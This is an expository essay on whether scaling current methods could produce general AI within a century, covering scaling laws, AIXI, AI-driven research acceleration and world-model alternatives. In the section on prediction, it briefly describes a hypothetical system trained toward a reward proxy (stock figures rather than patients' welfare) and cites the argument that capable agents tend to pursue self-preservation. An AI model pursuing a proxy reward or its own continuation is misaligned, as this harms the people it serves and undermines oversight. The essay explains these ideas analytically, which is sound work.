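# Whether engineered AI could reach strong general intelligence within a century, and how far its nature could be predicted

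## The two questions and the two routes to strong AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work that people do by thinking, such as playing chess, translating a letter or reading an X-ray. For most of the field's history, each machine did only one such job. A chess program that could beat a grandmaster could not answer a question about the weather. Researchers call a system that performs one task or a limited family of tasks narrow or weak AI. Strong AI here means a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual work.

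Two related questions about strong AI are whether engineers could reach it within about a century by enlarging and combining systems that began as narrow tools, and how well anyone could predict its nature. The second question includes why a machine built to surpass people may be harder to predict than one built to copy a human mind.

### Weak, strong and general

The phrase "strong AI" originally had a different meaning. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) used "weak AI" for the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, and "strong AI" for the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things and has other mental states. His main example was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. Given a story in which a man storms out of a restaurant because his hamburger arrived burnt,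 such a program could answer that the man did not eat it, even though the story doesn't include that detail. Searle accepted that the program could do this but denied that it understood anything. His argument was the Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese gives perfect Chinese answers by following rules for matching symbols.

Later writers used "strong AI" to mean general ability, whatever goes on inside the machine. A machine that did every intellectual job as well as people do while understanding nothing would be strong AI in this later sense, but not in Searle's. The later sense is the useful one here, because whether engineers can build a machine within a century that can do these jobs is a question about performance.

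Strong AI at about the level of a single human is now called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), George Musser recounted that the term was once a rallying point for a small group of researchers who held on to the old ambition during the "AI winter" of the 1990s, a lean period for the field. Many people now use the term loosely for something far above human ability. Musser distinguishes breadth of ability from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but, by at least one account, already general. OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived or was about to, but other researchers disagree.

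*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), defines AGI and superintelligence more carefully. It defines AGI as a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Since present models already beat people at many things, Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at a good number of tasks. Superintelligence ordinarily means a system well above human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks, which rules out a program like AlphaFold, however well it predicts the shapes of proteins. The paper requires more than this. Its superintelligence has to outdo tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The date is fixed because people with better tools can do more, and without a limit on tools the human side could meet any standard by first building a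 superintelligence and asking it for the answer.

### Building and copying

Engineers on the technology-led path try methods, measure the results on tasks and keep what scores well, so the product need not resemble a brain. The other route, brain emulation, means running a computer copy of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as the original would. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out a roadmap for this, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, described the procedure for general readers in The Conversation. Technicians would freeze or vitrify a brain, cut it into thin slices and image the slices with an array of microscopes. Software would trace the connections between neurons from the images. Programmers would then add a mathematical model of how each type of neuron behaves and run the whole structure on a very large computer. Nobody has done this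 with a human brain. Bostrom thought that it would take very sophisticated equipment but no deep new theory, because people can copy a mechanism without knowing why it works.

An engineered system succeeds if it performs its task, whereas an emulation has to match its original, including the original's weaknesses. An emulation of a poor chess player should play poor chess, which would be a failure in an engineered chess program.

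An emulation also needs more than outward likeness. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* distinguishes emulation from simulation using the example of a model trained on a person's diary. The model may well write in the diarist's voice. But if someone asks it about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent a plausible answer, because a diary holds far less information than the brain that wrote it. A true emulation would retrieve the stored memory or report that there is none. By this standard, today's language models are much closer to the diary model than to an emulation, so they belong to the technology-led path even though they learn from a vast amount of human writing.

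Bostrom's article sorts the branches of that path by how much the builders need to understand. People who derive a thinking machine from mathematical first principles would have to know what they were doing. People who borrow a few tricks from the brain, or who rely on sheer computing power, could succeed with much less insight into what they had built, and Bostrom thought both of these branches undesirable for that reason. Present systems combine the two, since their networks are loosely inspired by neurons and their strength depends heavily on the amount of computation used.

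### How engineers make a language model

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. The network consists of layers of simple calculating units, and each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. The weights determine the network's output for a given input, and nobody writes them by hand. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the process that produces them.

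Developers first collect and clean huge amounts of text, often with images and sound. In the next stage, pretraining, the network receives a stretch of text and gives a probability to each possible next piece. An algorithm compares this with the piece that actually came next and adjusts all the weights slightly to make that piece more probable. Training lowers the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct piece. This quantity is near zero when *p* is close to 1 and grows large as *p* approaches 0. The network goes through billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Predicting the next piece can require knowledge or skill, such as knowing the capital of Australia to continue a sentence about it, or doing some arithmetic to continue a worked sum.

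The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else reliably. Developers refine it with further examples of the behaviour they want, and then with reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, in which rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. In one version, people judge the answers, and the answers they prefer earn the reward. In another, a program checks the result of a calculation or runs a piece of code to see if it works. This second version needs no human example of how to reach the result, so the model can learn any method that passes the check.

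The last ingredient is computation at the time of use. Many recent models write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until someone grinds it and stays dry until it drowns. A model that skipped the intermediate steps answered "a sugar cube" and tried to reconcile sugar's whiteness with the riddle by saying the cube was dropped into coffee, while a model that wrote them out listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared each with the clues and chose the coffee bean. Developers also connect models to other software, such as a web browser, a memory or a tool for running code. A model that plans and acts through such tools to pursue a goal is an agent.

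"Scaling" means using more computation, more data and a larger network with broadly the same method. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, had 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, and its successor GPT-3 had 175 billion. For years the word referred mainly to pretraining. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 the gains have come increasingly from later training and from computation during use, so anyone who claims that "scaling works" now needs to specify which stage they mean.

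A more efficient algorithm needs less computation to get the same result, so researchers speak of effective compute, which is computation adjusted for better algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computation per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and the computation needed for a given result falls to about a third. Effective compute would then grow by a factor of 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25 a year, which they round down to ten. Ten years of tenfold growth would multiply it by ten billion. All three estimates are uncertain, and multiplying them compounds the uncertainty. The growth rate of effective compute also doesn't determine how fast ability will rise. Ability might rise by only one step a year, if each equal step requires ten times as much effective compute as the last, or it might grow tenfold a year, if it rises in proportion to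 effective compute.

### Three meanings of "emerge"

People on all sides say that strong AI might "emerge" from present technology, and they mean at least three things by it.

The first is that an ability appears as a model grows. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, give the example of GPT-3, which could take up a new task from a typed description, with no further training. They call this an emergent result of scale that nobody had trained for or expected. A 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues gave the standard definition: an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, object that the literature has since applied the word both to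 sudden jumps in test scores and to any skill outside the explicit training, and that neither has much to do with emergence as physicists understand it. They say emergence requires a new and simpler description that still predicts. For example, engineers can work out how water flows from bulk quantities such as mass and pressure, without tracking individual molecules. This is a stricter test than a surprising score, and a model can pass many exams without meeting it.

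Generality in its second meaning arises from many limited systems working together. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, call the result a patchwork AGI and illustrate it with a financial report. One agent divides up the job. Another searches for market news and company filings, a third extracts the revenue and income figures from the filings, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyse the trend. The first agent then combines the results. The group can produce the report, though no member could do so alone. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) makes the same point with an economic model of firms, in which a team of coders and writers has both skills although no member has both.

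The financial report example shows that skills can be combined, but a financial report is far from the full range of human work, so the example doesn't show that combining skills produces generality. Coordinating agents is also harder than the patchwork picture suggests. *Organizing Intelligence* describes how OpenAI researchers ran thousands of agents in parallel on open mathematical problems and found that training tends to settle into a state where each agent works alone and no division of labour develops. Tomašev and colleagues present the patchwork as a hypothesis about a future network of agents.

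Strong AI might also emerge in a third sense, without anyone having designed it as such. A mild form of this is already normal practice. Bommasani and colleagues define emergence as behaviour that is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed", and on their account people have explicitly constructed less and less over the field's history. Programmers once specified how to do a task. From the 1990s, learning algorithms worked this out from examples, though experts still chose which features of the data to look at. From about 2010, deep networks found the features too. A company that sets out to build an AGI in this way intends the result but leaves its inner workings to the training.

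In the stronger form, nobody intends even the result. A developer tests a single model before release and so has a chance to notice what it can do. Nobody has that chance with a network of agents that belong to many different firms, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that a patchwork AGI might go unrecognised at first. It could emerge gradually as agents gain skills, or abruptly when someone introduces better software for distributing work among them. They propose watching for groups of agents that routinely solve tasks, across many fields, that no member can solve alone.

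These meanings are easy to confuse. For instance, evidence that abilities grow smoothly with scale would count against sudden jumps, but not against the point that nobody designed the abilities.

### What there is to predict

"Can we predict advanced AI?" is likewise several questions. Suppose a hospital group buys a future AI system to run its pharmacies. The managers might want to know how capable it is, including what share of orders it will get right and whether it could also negotiate prices. They might ask how it works inside, meaning which computations lead from a patient's record to an order. They might ask what it aims at. Training may have produced a system that tries to get patients their medicines, or one that tries to reach the stock figures that earned reward, and on most days the two would act alike. The managers might also ask what the system will do next, for example when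 a supplier fails. Finally, they might ask what will result, which depends on everyone else too. If the system in every hospital responds to a rumour by buying early, the outcome is a national shortage that none of the systems aimed at.

Answering one of these questions seldom answers the others. The managers could not learn from excellent test scores which of the two aims their system had, since a system with either aim would do well. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, made the gap between ability and aims a general claim, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He still gave three grounds for predicting a system's aims. First, the designers may have succeeded in giving the system the goal they chose. Second, a system made from a human template, such as an emulation, may inherit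 that person's motives if the copying and any later enhancement do not corrupt them. Third, some intermediate objectives, such as staying in existence, are useful for so many final goals that an intelligent agent is likely to pursue them whatever its final goal.

Of these, copying a brain offers inheritance most directly. With a system built for performance, observers have to rely more on the skill of its designers and on general reasoning about goals, and the designers may have left most of the inner workings to training. This is the main reason to suspect that a machine built to surpass people would be harder to predict than a copied brain. The question about a century of engineering concerns capability, while the question about prediction covers how the system works, what it aims at, what it does next and what results.

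## The view that enlarging present methods is enough

Some researchers think that engineers already have the method that will lead to strong AI, and that the remaining work is mostly to apply more computation to it. For most of them, the method includes pretraining, the later stages of training, the computation a model uses while answering, and groups of models that work together, because extra computation improves each of these.

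### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation beat all others in the long run. He attributed this to the falling price of computation. Researchers who treat the available computation as fixed can improve a program only by adding human knowledge to it. That helps at first, but a few years later much more computation is available, and a simpler program that can use it overtakes theirs.

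In 1997 a computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through enormous numbers of possible continuations. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to build in human understanding of the game, and they objected that "brute force" was not how people played. Search also beat built-in human understanding in Go 20 years later, using programs that learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition of the 1970s, statistical programs beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Computer-vision researchers once told their programs to look for edges or simple solid shapes, but modern networks learn what to look for from examples.

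Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving indefinitely with more computation. He thought the contents of minds were far too complicated for people to write into a machine, so builders should supply only the means of discovering things. People who favour scaling use this to answer the common complaint that nobody has given language models a proper theory of grammar, physical objects or other people. On Sutton's account, programs that contained such theories fell behind.

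This history supports the case for scaling only up to a point. Sutton chose his examples in hindsight, and each had a clear measure of success, such as winning a chess game or matching a transcript to a recording. Genewein and colleagues add that extra computation for blind search achieves little in almost any realistic problem, including chess. The gains came from making search more efficient, for example by learning to estimate which positions are promising so that the program can ignore most of the others. The lesson also does not specify which general method to enlarge, and Sutton now doubts that language models are the right one.

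### Scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many models of different sizes and found that prediction error fell along a smooth curve as they increased the network's size, the training data or the computation. Some of these trends held over a more than ten-million-fold increase. The network's shape, such as its number of layers, mattered much less. A company could therefore train a few small models, extend the curve and estimate how well a large one would predict text before paying to train it.

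Kaplan's team advised putting most of any extra computation into a larger network. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). After training more than 400 models, they concluded that the network and its data should grow in equal proportion. They then built Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). It outperformed DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had used about the same computation with four times as many parameters and roughly a fifth of the text.

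Hoffmann's team summarised their results in a formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

*L* is the model's average prediction error per token, measured as the average of −log *p* (using natural logarithms), which training is meant to lower. *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the error that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data, because nobody can be certain of the next word in a novel. The second term is the extra error from the network's limited size, and the third is the extra error from limited data. *A* and *B* set the size of those two terms, and the exponents *a* and *b* determine how quickly they shrink as *N* and *D* grow.

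The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For Chinchilla, the network term is 406.4 divided by 70 billion to the power 0.34, or about 0.0835, and the data term is about 0.1632. Their sum, about 0.247, is the part of the error that more scale could remove. Training computation is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text require about a hundred times as much computation. The table gives the results under these constants.

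| | Parameters | Tokens | Relative computation | Reducible error | *L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 0.247 | 1.937 |
| Larger network only | 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 10 | 0.201 | 1.891 |
| More text only | 70 billion | 14 trillion | 10 | 0.169 | 1.859 |
| Both | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 0.124 | 1.814 |

A hundredfold increase in computation thus halves the reducible error, but the change looks smaller when expressed as a probability. The typical probability that the model assigns to the correct next token (strictly, the geometric mean, e^(−L)) rises from 14.4% to 16.3%, and under this fit no model could exceed 18.5%.

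In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the constants by recovering the data points from one of Hoffmann's graphs and refitting the formula. The published constants fitted those points poorly and disagreed with two other estimates in Hoffmann's own paper. Their stated margins of error were also so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 training runs, when Hoffmann's team had probably made fewer than 500. The new fit was E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. With these constants, Chinchilla's reducible error is about 0.157, and a hundredfold increase in computation reduces it to about 0.069. That is a larger share of the reducible error than with the published constants, but there is less error to remove, so the improvement drops from 0.123 to 0.088.

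This correction did not change the form of the law. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research institute RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count the regularity of scaling laws among the few inputs to AI forecasting with real predictive value. They also warn that AGI forecasters have almost no past forecasts to check their methods against. A scaling law predicts a model's average error over a large body of text, but nobody can tell from it whether the model will be able to plan a clinical trial. Researchers also disagree about whether such abilities arrive gradually or suddenly.

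### From prediction to general ability

The usual argument that a small fall in prediction error makes a machine more generally able starts from the fact that prediction and compression are the same task. A compression program that uses a model's predictions can store each token in about −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. A token given a probability of one half takes one bit, and one given 1/1024 takes ten. The average prediction error is therefore a measure of the compressed text's length per token. Chinchilla's error of 1.937 nats per token corresponds to about 2.79 bits.

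Shortening a text further means finding patterns in it. Suppose a file contains a million long multiplications with their answers. A program that multiplies can regenerate the answers, so they don't have to be stored. Supporters of scaling argue that training on text works similarly. A model first learns simple patterns such as spelling and stock phrases. After that, more and more of the remaining error comes from places where the next word depends on a fact, a calculation or a chain of reasoning. Improvements there barely reduce the average error. If one token in a hundred depends on a piece of reasoning, and learning to do it raises the model's probability for those tokens from 1% to 90%, the average error falls by only 0.045.

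Genewein and colleagues connect this to the ideal predictor that Ray Solomonoff described mathematically in the 1960s. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and averages their predictions, giving each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. Shorter programs therefore count for more. After 0101010101, a program that repeats "01" for ever outweighs a longer one that prints the same ten digits and then switches to zeros. No method makes fewer errors on average across all computable processes, when simple processes are weighted most heavily.

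Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are both among the paper's authors, extended the idea from prediction to action. In 2007 they proposed measuring the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here μ is an environment, which includes a rule for giving rewards, and *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in it. *K*(μ) is the length of the shortest program that could simulate the environment. The sum runs over all computable environments and gives simple ones the most weight. A high score requires generality. A chess program scores badly because it gets a large reward in one environment and almost none in the others.

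Hutter's AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score on this measure. It uses Solomonoff's predictor as its model of the world and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward over time. It explores without being instructed to. It will try an unfamiliar lever if what it might learn could bring more reward later, and leave the lever alone once it knows enough. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can carry out the calculations it requires. Programs can approximate it, and the approximations improve with more computation, although the simplest ones need very rapidly growing amounts of computation for each equal improvement.

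The argument for language models has two steps. First, a large network that learns to predict a very broad collection of data is a limited approximation of the ideal predictor. Second, AIXI's predictor could in principle do most of AIXI's work, so engineers who add planning and decision-making to a good enough predictor should get a general agent. Pretraining followed by reinforcement learning and search at the time of use looks much like this approach. Genewein and colleagues conclude that present methods might reach even superintelligence without meeting a fundamental theoretical barrier.

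They call these arguments "neither complete nor conclusive". Nobody knows how far training with rewards teaches a model to plan in the way the recipe requires, and present models are weak at learning continually from experience and at planning robustly. An average over all computable worlds may also be the wrong measure for a machine that has to work in this one. The authors compare the theory to thermodynamics, which explains how engines work but not how to build one. The argument does make it more reasonable to expect broad ability from better prediction, but it does not estimate the computation needed to match a person, so it cannot show that the route is feasible.

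### When the text runs out

Hoffmann's formula also supports an objection to relying on scale. If Chinchilla's training text stayed at 1.4 trillion tokens while its network grew without limit, the data term would remain at 0.163, about two thirds of the original reducible error. Larger networks need more text, and people do not write fast enough to supply it. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will exhaust the stock of high-quality text later this decade. Images, sound and above all video would extend the supply of training data for a time.

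The obvious reply is to train on text that models write, after using computation to improve it. Without that step, models that learn repeatedly from their own output stop improving and can deteriorate. A precedent for improving output this way is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go without studying any human games. Its network suggested promising moves, and a search through their consequences usually found a better move than the network's first choice. Training then taught the network to suggest the better move straight away, so the next search started from better suggestions. The equivalent for a language model is to generate many solutions to a problem, keep the ones that pass a check and train on those.

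Simulation is another source of data. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent learned from a very large set of tasks generated by a program, and another automatic procedure selected the most useful records of simulated play for training. Wherever a good simulator exists, more computation can produce more data. Genewein and colleagues therefore think the data shortage may slow progress without stopping it.

Both replies depend on telling good results from bad ones. The rules of chess determine who won, and a simulator is useful only as far as it resembles what it simulates. Nothing comparable exists for judging a proposed research programme or political advice. Manufactured data therefore relieves the shortage most in mathematics, programming and games.

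### Rewards and longer thinking

Those are also the fields in which the newer kinds of scaling have achieved most. According to Genewein and colleagues, the later stages of training have begun to use as much computation as pretraining, and even more. After training, developers also let models use more computation on each problem. The paper lists some of the results. OpenAI used AI to construct a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can become infinite within a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI also generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In less than two weeks, AI converted Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another. These results would be unexpected if models could only repeat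 their training text.

Work of this kind can be checked, for example by a program that verifies proofs or a set of software tests. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, has tried to find out how far the gains extend beyond such work. It rates tasks by how long people need for them and measures how long a task models can complete. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November 2026, includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the length of task models could complete had been doubling every four months in the earlier version, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. The models' judgement lagged behind these abilities. When METR asked models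 to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Supporters of scaling can accept these results, because a lag is compatible with steady improvement, and developers turned to large-scale reinforcement learning only recently. They have more difficulty settling what counts as a present method. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that today's combination of pretraining, later training and extra computation during use will not reach human-level AGI as it stands. They expect that models will need to keep learning after release, remember far more and make sounder decisions over long periods. They class these additions as an evolution of the current approach, since many people are already working on them with the largest models. They reserve "paradigm shift" for a completely new kind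 of network or training. The scaling view remains plausible under that classification, but if continual learning counts as a new idea, the view is false by their own account.

### Adding up agents

Engineers can also use computation to run more models. Unlike a human firm, a firm made of AI agents could copy a trained worker exactly, including its memories, and its chief executive could in effect talk to every employee at once. Genewein and colleagues think that large groups of this kind could become far more capable than any single member. But their argument assumes that each member is already about as able as a person, so it does not settle whether narrower systems could add up to a general one.

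Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a single ever-larger model is the wrong goal and that a team of specialist models could do better. Training a single model means minimising its average error over all tasks. If the best weights for accounting differ from the best weights for poetry, the result is a compromise that is ideal for neither. They also compare how quickly a single model and a team learn. If an input takes *m* numbers to describe, a learner that knows nothing about the problem's structure needs examples from every part of an *m*-dimensional space, and its error falls only as n^(−1/m) with *n* examples. If the problem divides into *K* parts, each needing at most *d* numbers, a team with one specialist per part has an error of roughly K × n^(−1/d). With a trillion examples, 100 dimensions for the whole problem, and ten parts of six dimensions each, the single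 learner's error is about 0.76 and the team's about 0.10, ignoring constant factors.

The size of this advantage depends on the generous assumptions that the tasks separate cleanly and that some mechanism sends each one to the right specialist almost without error. The comparison also assumes that the single learner starts with no knowledge of structure, whereas large networks discover a good deal of structure in training. Some of these networks, called "mixture of experts" models, also do their own routing by activating only some of their parts for each input.

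There is little practical evidence so far for a division of labour. Genewein and colleagues observe that the members of today's groups are mostly copies of one general model with different instructions, and that the groups gain more from working in parallel than from specialising. Groups can get more out of an ability their members already have, but the evidence that groups of specialists can produce generality is still mainly theoretical.

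### AI that does AI research

If today's methods fall short, AI might help people find better ones. In what researchers call recursive self-improvement, AI speeds up the development of better AI, which then speeds up development further. The improvement could come from better code, chip designs or training data, or from better ways of dividing work among agents.

OpenAI tracks its own progress towards this in *Research acceleration* (2026). Without help, its agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied with the kind of work, from 79% for watching over training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) also reports OpenAI's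 caution that the rise may come partly from researchers changing which tasks they hand over. The median researcher in an OpenAI survey would have given up 40% of their team's staff to keep the agents.

Outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that ability at Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent more. Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR wrote that much of the removed material had several plausible interpretations.

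Speeding up one part of research also does not necessarily speed up the whole by the same factor. Thomas Kwa of METR, giving a personal view, has examined what happens if work other than coding is the bottleneck. If coding takes half of a project's time and agents make it eight times as fast, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/8 of its former time, so it goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even instantaneous coding would only double the speed, unless the agents also took over some of the other work.

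A more general objection is that research gets harder as a field matures, because people make the easy discoveries first. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Genewein and colleagues reply that training 18 times as many human scientists takes decades, but if effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many artificial ones at the same cost after about 15 months.

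The reply is strong once a machine can do a researcher's whole job. Before then, it assumes much of what the objection puts in doubt, though the fact that agents finish nearly half of the shorter tasks is some evidence for it. More researchers would also need more experiments, and experiments on large models take time and computation. Genewein and colleagues add that self-improvement could stall without a reliable way to measure whether a new system is more intelligent in general, particularly once it surpasses the people judging it. Designing such measurements is one of the tasks that METR set, and the only one on which its staff found nothing useful in the models' work.

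## The view that an important idea is still missing

Many researchers expect engineers to build strong AI but doubt that enlarging language models will be enough. People usually cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scholarly society, in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought scaling "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* describes the question as being about large language models. The association's March 2025 report uses the broader phrase "scaling up current AI approaches", and those approaches have since changed. At the time of the survey, developers had only just begun to use reinforcement learning on a large scale. Some respondents also took the absence of GPT-5 as a sign of stagnation, but OpenAI has since released it and several successors.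 The survey is therefore good evidence that specialists distrusted the methods of 2024, but weaker evidence about the methods of late 2026.

More recently, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that existing techniques might reach AGI "with some innovation", but that there is a roughly 50% chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing. The quotes are from *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the newsletter Transformer.

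People who think an important idea is still missing disagree about what it is and how much would have to change. If engineers can add the missing piece to a present model, the scaling view needs only an amendment. If they can't, they would have to replace pretraining on human data as the foundation.

### A model of the physical world

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist to found a company, AMI, with a reported $1 billion. As of July 2026, he granted that language models are useful, handle sequences of symbols well and pass exams, but maintained that they will not lead to real intelligence (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

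LeCun supports this with a calculation, which he restated in an interview that 凤凰网's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reported in November. Almost all the public text on the internet comes to 20 to 30 trillion tokens. At three bytes each, that is 60 to 90 terabytes, or roughly 100. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in its first four years, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, which adds up to about 115 terabytes. A four-year-old has taken in as much data through the eyes alone as the largest models get from text. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI, because text records only a narrow and abstract part of what people know about objects, space and causes.

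Equal numbers of bytes can hold very different amounts of useful information. A million-character physics textbook takes up about one megabyte, the same as half a second of the child's vision, and most of that half second repeats the one before. Children born blind receive none of these 115 terabytes and still learn to reason as well as other people, though they can learn from touch, hearing and their own movements. LeCun could fairly answer that repetition helps, since a learner finds regularities by predicting one part of the data from another. But the argument then depends on what video contains, and the totals no longer prove much. The conclusion is also narrower than it sounds, because developers already train on images, sound and video as well as text.

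His stronger objection concerns how a machine should learn from video. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next token because its vocabulary is limited, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a film. In a video of a cyclist riding past a hedge on a windy day, the cyclist's position a second later is easy to predict, but the position of each leaf is not. Much of the error of a network that has to predict every pixel will therefore come from the leaves, and making the network larger will not make them more predictable.

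LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA, which predicts a summary of the scene instead of the pixels. An encoder *E* turns the present scene *x* into a list of numbers, called a representation, and does the same for the later scene *y*. A predictor *P* estimates the later representation from the earlier one and from any action *a* taken in between. Training reduces the distance

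‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖

The encoder can reduce this distance by dropping what nobody could predict, such as the leaves, and keeping the cyclist. The distance would be zero if the encoder gave every scene the same representation, so designers add a condition that keeps the representations of different scenes apart. To plan, the system runs the predictor on many candidate actions and chooses those whose predicted result is closest to the representation of the goal. Transformer reports that a robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2, a version of this design, followed commands to move objects it had not seen before.

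Experiments testing whether language models lack such a model of the world have given mixed results. In 2022 researchers trained a small GPT only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They found a representation of the board inside the network, which it used to choose moves. Other researchers trained networks to give driving directions in New York City. The directions were nearly flawless, but the map the researchers recovered from the network was full of impossible streets. LeCun and Randall Balestriero offer new evidence in an October 2026 paper. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (Cadot, 2026) reports that the paper credits a small model with a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size.

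The alternatives are at an early stage. Google's Genie 3 generates scenes that an AI agent can explore for only a few minutes, and the head of Odyssey, a company that builds such systems, compared the current ones to GPT-2. This route also depends on scale, because the systems need far more data to improve. The best kind, first-person video of ordinary tasks, is so scarce that companies pay people to film themselves cooking with cameras on their foreheads.

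A machine need not be able to load a dishwasher to count as strong AI in the sense of intellectual work. LeCun's side would say that the same gap affects office work, because breaking a goal like entering a new market into steps also requires predicting what each step will cause. Genewein and colleagues expect reliable world models either to emerge in training or to be added to present systems, but they also give explicit world models as an example of what a paradigm shift might bring. The Othello result favours the view that no paradigm shift is needed, since it shows that next-token prediction can produce a world model, though the New York result shows that good predictions do not guarantee one.

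### Learning from experience

A language model's weights stay fixed after training, so a user who corrects a mistake one day may have to correct it again the next. A larger model would contain more knowledge at release, but its weights would still be fixed. Developers cannot simply keep training the model, because new training tends to overwrite old skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

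Richard Sutton and David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at DeepMind until 2026, think that learning from experience should be the foundation of AI. In a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they described agents that learn over months or years from the measured results of their own actions. A health assistant might track someone's sleep and exercise, try different advice and keep what works. They argued that human judges can reward only the ideas they already recognise as good, so a system that learns from their judgements will miss better ones.

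Learning to act from records of other people's actions also has a technical flaw, which Genewein and colleagues call self-delusion. Suppose a model is trained on hospital notes in which doctors prescribe an antibiotic after seeing a scan, but the notes omit the scan. In these notes, a prescription is good evidence of an infection. If the model then prescribes the antibiotic on a guess, it may treat its own prescription as evidence that the patient is infected. More notes of the same kind would strengthen the mistake. A system that acts and observes the consequences can learn that its own prescriptions do not cause infections or reveal them.

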